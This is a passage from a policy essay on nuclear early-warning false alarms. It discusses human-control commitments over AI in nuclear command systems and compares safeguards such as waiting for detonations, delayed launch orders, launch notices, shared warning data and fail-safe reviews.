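In the US–China statement, made at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such commitment the two countries had made together, but a country could honour it and still automate every step before that decision. If a leader ordered a launch because of a classifier's mistake, a human would still have made the decision. Russia joined neither this statement nor the 2022 one.

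Section 1638 has a similar gap. It mentions early-warning networks once, as something that AI might make more secure. Its statement of policy is about later steps, where AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by ..." or the checks that show an order is authentic. These protect against a launch that the president did not order, but not against one that the president orders because of a false alarm.

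STRATCOM goes further by pledging to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions, both those "informing" a president's decision and those carrying it out. A missile warning informs such a decision, so a natural reading of the pledge would include it.

It is hard to say which actions are critical. Since the Cold War, warning software has discarded signals below a threshold without anyone approving each one. If a new program deletes a faint track from a real missile, no person is in the loop at that step, and the president never hears of it. A strict reading of the pledge would forbid automatic filtering, which every warning system needs. Under a loose reading, an officer reading a combined score aloud would be enough. Neither STRATCOM nor the three governments have publicly chosen between these readings.

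Gillibrand's bill is more specific about what human control requires. Before the military deployed a high-consequence AI system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had met several conditions, where they applied:

- Realistic tests, including tests against an enemy's interference where feasible.
- A record of the system's known limitations, failure modes and assumptions.
- Clear procedures for trained operators to override the system or switch it off.
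- A fallback for when the system fails or behaves strangely.
- Logs that investigators could use afterwards.

The people responsible for a decision would also need a way to report uncertainty and odd outputs to their superiors, the practical ability to pause or override the system, and access to the information behind its conclusions. They would need that access only "to the extent technically feasible", which is a large exception for programs whose reasoning is hard to explain.

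These conditions would suit early warning well, but the bill would not automatically require them there. Its definition of a high-consequence system mentions any use related to NC3, but the only nuclear uses on its compulsory list are choosing targets and launching or detonating a weapon. The defence secretary could add warning software but would not have to. The list also includes "intelligence fusion" for lethal operations. A program that combined satellite and radar data for a nuclear warning might therefore not need the approval required for one that combined intelligence for an air strike.

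The bill is only a proposal, and Congress could close that gap by adding a few words. The record of assumptions would be useful either way, because it would put part of a classifier's implicit threat model back into a document that other people could read. The record would not stop an engineer from overlooking the Moon, but a reader might notice that it was missing.

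## Designs that limit the harm of a false alarm nobody foresaw

A written record of assumptions helps only if a reader notices what is missing. If nobody thinks of the Moon, a radar may one day report it as an attack. Governments can still decide in advance how much their forces may do in response to such a report. The number of mistaken launches depends on two factors:

mistaken launches a year = false alarms a year × chance that a false alarm leads to a launch

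Better sensors and longer lists of causes reduce the number of false alarms, mostly those from causes somebody has thought of. Limits on what an alarm can set off reduce the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, and they can work even if nobody ever learns the cause. In the toy warning system, an overlooked cause produced 0.05 false alarms a year. If all of them would otherwise lead to a launch, a rule that prevented 99 in 100 of those launches, whatever the cause of the alarm, would reduce mistaken launches from about one in 20 years to one in 2,000.

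### Waiting for explosions

Soviet procedure held back the launch order until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. The Moon can look like a missile on radar, but it cannot cause a nuclear explosion, so mistaking it for an attack would not have met this condition. Podvig considers the decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important factor in managing the risk from Soviet false alarms.

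Equipment that detects explosions can make mistakes too. In February 2013 a meteor blew up over the Russian region of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred thousand tonnes of TNT. Under the Soviet procedure, though, a false report of an explosion would have had to follow a false warning of an attack. If the detectors gave one false report a year, at random, the chance of it coming in the half hour after a given false warning would be about 1 in 17,500. With 2.7 serious false alarms a year, the American rate in 1979–80, the two would coincide about once in 6,500 years. A fault or an intruder in a computer that handled both kinds of data could make this far more likely.

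Opponents of waiting fear that a first strike would leave too little to retaliate with. In the 1970s American planners worried that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy the command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos. According to Falcone and colleagues, this fear led the United States to adopt launch under attack in 1979, and in the 1980s the military extended the policy to missiles on submarines.

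Falcone and colleagues reply that the silos are less vulnerable than planners feared. They cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it, partly because Russia would have emptied many of the silos that American missiles were meant to hit.

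Submarines strengthen this reply. Under the limits of New START, the last US–Russian arms treaty, an American missile submarine carried 20 missiles with an estimated four or five warheads each, so one surviving submarine could strike 80 to 100 targets. Soviet planners accepted about as many from their entire force of mobile missile launchers. Podvig cites a document in which they expected only about 15% of these launchers to survive an attack, and calculated that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

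Russia has more reason to fear a disarming strike than the Soviet Union did in the 1970s, when American missiles were not accurate enough for one. They have since become much more accurate. Russia also keeps fewer of its warheads on submarines than the United States does, so the case for waiting before launching is stronger for the United States.

A strike on the leadership is a harder problem, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. The Soviet Union prepared reserve command posts, and American presidents once gave senior officers advance authority to order a launch. Both arrangements leave the decision to people who may know less about what has happened. Outsiders cannot judge how well the American command network would hold up. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) covers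 this question, but its findings are classified and no redacted version exists.

Giving up launch on warning might also weaken deterrence, if an enemy concluded that a sudden strike could succeed. But an enemy that acted on that conclusion would risk its own survival. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedure to the United States, which was sceptical when Moscow pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Waiting protects a country from its own false alarms whether or not its enemy believes that it will wait. If the attack is real, a prompt launch would not save anyone from the missiles already in flight, because retaliation cannot stop them.

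American law makes part of this change difficult. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the defence act for 2022 barred the military from reducing the alert level of its land-based missiles. A president could still decide not to fire them on a warning alone while keeping them on alert. The headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that American policy may have changed since most of these arguments appeared.

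### Reversible steps before irreversible ones

A false alarm does less harm if commanders can undo the response, as in June 1980, when SAC's crews started their engines and then shut them down. Commanders can therefore take reversible steps on weaker evidence than they would need for irreversible ones.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, has proposed extending this principle to the launch order. Under his proposal, which Falcone and colleagues describe as "decide under attack", a president who received a warning could order a strike that would begin only after a delay. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would still carry it out if the president died or lost contact. The president could include the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground, to avoid alarming the other side.

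With this design, a president would no longer have to choose within minutes between launching and perhaps losing control. But it would also change what happens if a message fails to get through.

| Step | What follows if nobody sends another message |
|---|---|
| SAC crews start their engines | The bombers stay on the ground |
| Soviet leaders send the preliminary command | No launch, unless a reserve post confirms nuclear explosions and the loss of the leaders |
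| A US president gives a delayed order | The strike goes ahead |

The delayed order takes effect unless the president cancels it. Submerged submarines are hard to reach quickly, so some might miss the cancellation. Suppose, for illustration, that ten submarines receive such an order and each has an independent 1% chance of missing the cancellation. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

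Falcone and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. An adversary might send a convincing false signal through several systems, wait for the president's order, and then disrupt communications. They reply that the delay would help, and that other communication channels would still work because no real attack had destroyed them. This reply is reasonable for an accidental false alarm, but less so for an adversary who has prepared to disrupt those channels too. A safer version would make the order lapse unless the forces confirmed nuclear explosions. This version would resemble the Soviet procedure and have the same difficulty with a strike on the leadership.

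Reversible steps can also provoke the other side. If one country disperses its forces because of a false alarm, the other may detect real preparations for war and do the same. Each country could undo its own step, but neither may want to go first. The Soviet Union avoided some of this danger because it never kept its bombers on high alert or flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. Its planners expected a war to follow a long crisis that would give them time to prepare.

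Engineers could try to make a launch reversible by fitting missiles with devices that destroy them in flight. An official American review considered this in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a study group identified five options: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. NTI found little public information about what the group recommended or what the military did in response.

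An enemy who obtained the codes for a device that destroys missiles after launch could disarm the country that installed it. Even a perfectly secure device would not completely undo a launch, because the other country's satellites might have detected the missiles within a minute or so. Its leaders would have a true warning of missiles in flight, and perhaps only a few minutes to decide whether to believe that the missiles would be destroyed.

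### Launch notices, shared data and direct lines

Launch notices make false alarms rarer if they reach the right radar crews, which Norway's notice apparently did not in 1995. But they cover only rockets, so they can't prevent false alarms with other causes, such as radar echoes from the rising moon.

Direct contact between governments could help with false alarms from a wider range of causes. An American–Soviet agreement of 1971 obliges each side to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement would cover an alarm caused by the Moon, even if nobody had foreseen that the Moon could cause one. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line for urgent messages since 1963.

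In 2000 the two countries went further and agreed to share data from their warning systems at a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers were to work together. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, cites the "need to minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the centre would also have stored launch notices. A temporary joint centre had already operated successfully over the New Year of 2000, in case the date change disrupted the countries' computers.

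The permanent centre never opened. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* cites Admiral James Ellis, who said the two sides had yet to settle several issues, including who would pay and who would be liable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, which describes a study of the idea, calls the centre "potentially pathbreaking" but non-operational.

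Even if it had opened, Russian officers would have had to trust data from the country they suspected of attacking them, and an attacker would also claim to have launched nothing. In the earlier illustration, an alarm during a crisis had a 27% chance of being real. Suppose the United States would always send "no launch" data when it was not attacking, and would manage to send the same data falsely in 90% of real attacks. Receiving the data would then lower the chance only to 25%. If Russia had its own satellites that would miss 5% of attacks, and they detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%.

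This supports a proposal from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, which criticised the centre and wanted the United States to help Russia obtain its own reliable warning satellites. But the figure of 90% may be too pessimistic about shared data. If officers from both countries had watched live data together for years, an attacker would find it much harder to fake data showing no missiles than to lie over the telephone.

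Launch notices have become less certain since New START expired on 5 February 2026. Tandon (2026) reports in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that the White House said it knew of no agreement to keep to the treaty's terms in the meantime. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urges Russia and the United States to keep announcing their missile tests, which he describes as a practice under New START. A 1988 agreement also requires them to give at least 24 hours' notice. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe that agreement, but it is unclear whether both countries still do.

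In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give at least a day's notice of launches of long-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the call, according to the state broadcaster RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026).

Other contacts have had mixed results. On the day New START expired, American and Russian officials agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Six months later the two governments were holding no talks on arms control, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026),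 an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen that nuclear risks need to be reduced. Agreeing on this does not commit any of them to send a notice or share data.

### Fail-safe reviews and incident reports

In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of its weapons. A government can order one without negotiating with anyone. Reviewers from outside the programme may know things that its designers do not, and such knowledge would have helped in most of the false alarms described earlier.

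The United States held its first such review in 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to NTI's summary, the committee heard from outside authorities, had teams attack its ideas and took account of dissenting views. It also considered joint initiatives with Russia to provide timely warning of launches. Andreasen, who worked on defence policy for the National Security Council during the 1990s, writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) that the review produced more than 50 steps.

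The best-documented result is a set of coded locks on missile submarines, which the Navy had finished installing by 1996 or 1997. These locks protect against a crew that fires without permission. They would not prevent a launch if the president believed a false alarm and ordered one, because the crew would then receive the codes. The example fail-safe measures in NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, such as the rule that no one can launch a weapon alone, have the same limitation.

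In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a second review, an independent study of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, to be conducted in a similar way to the first. The Defense Department said in its October 2022 policy review that the study would include the systems for tactical warning and attack assessment. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes the study's aim as finding safeguards against mistaken use, "including through false warning of an attack".

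The review ended in 2024, and officials briefed Congress on it. NTI had campaigned for the review, but its project page gives no findings. The public therefore knows that the review was meant to examine false warnings, but not whether it found a gap in the warning system or whether anyone has closed one.

Machine learning may soon make the review outdated. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central. If engineers retrain a classifier every year, the first two assumptions could stop holding between reviews.

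Reviewers, like designers, can overlook a possible cause of false alarms. They are more likely to learn of a new one if crews report every odd signal, including those that led to nothing. American aviation has had a similar reporting system since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

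Nuclear forces have strong reasons to keep such reports secret, because a list of the signals that fool a radar would help an enemy fool it. But secrecy also keeps the information from people who could learn from it. Podvig finds no systematic public record of Soviet and Russian incidents, and does not know whether the responsible institutions learned from them internally. He adds that even within a country's nuclear forces, one part may not hear about another's mistakes. In the United States, much of the 1992 report is still classified.

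A partial solution would be to give a reporting office with security clearance access to every service and contractor. The office would publish only the number of incidents and their general causes, after engineers had made repairs. Some causes would be safe to share with rivals. For example, the Moon can mislead any country's radar, and an American warning about it would have made a mistaken Soviet launch less likely.

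### The same alarm on a quiet day and in a crisis

A new radar might report the rising Moon as a group of missiles. Leaders would have more reason to believe this false report two weeks into a confrontation, when forces were on alert and they already expected an attack, than when relations between the nuclear powers were calm.

People also judge evidence differently in a crisis. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) write that leaders under pressure rely more on mental shortcuts and intuition. Soviet officers could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis. During such a crisis, the same expectation would make a false alarm easier to believe. Fear can also make leaders more careful, and Podvig sees some evidence of such caution during the war in Ukraine.

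| Measure | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for nuclear explosions | Works, because the Moon causes none | Works, if leaders keep to the rule |
| Reversible steps | Work, because crews can stand down | Work less well, because forces have already taken many of them and the other side may react |
| A delayed launch order | Works if every crew receives the cancellation | Riskier, because communications may be overloaded or under attack |
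| Destroying missiles in flight | Might limit the damage | Might come too late to prevent retaliation |
| Launch notices | No help | No help |
| Shared data or a direct line | Helps, though officers would probably doubt the alarm anyway | Helps only if leaders trust the other side |
| Fail-safe reviews and incident reports | Help only if somebody found the gap beforehand | The same |

Only waiting for explosions before retaliating would reliably prevent a launch in both cases, even if every officer and adviser believed the alarm. Reversible steps still help in a crisis, but mainly by giving leaders something to do while they wait. Notices of rocket launches are worth keeping because they prevent a different kind of false alarm, in which a real rocket is mistaken for an attack.

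A country is most likely to abandon the rule about explosions in a conventional war, when it needs the rule most. Ordinary missiles might hit radars or command posts, and leaders could fear that the next ones would be nuclear. They might then switch to launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. A government can make this less likely by training its leaders to wait. American presidents have had little such practice. The Cipher Brief reported that, apart from Jimmy Carter, presidents since Richard Nixon had refused invitations to take part in nuclear exercises.
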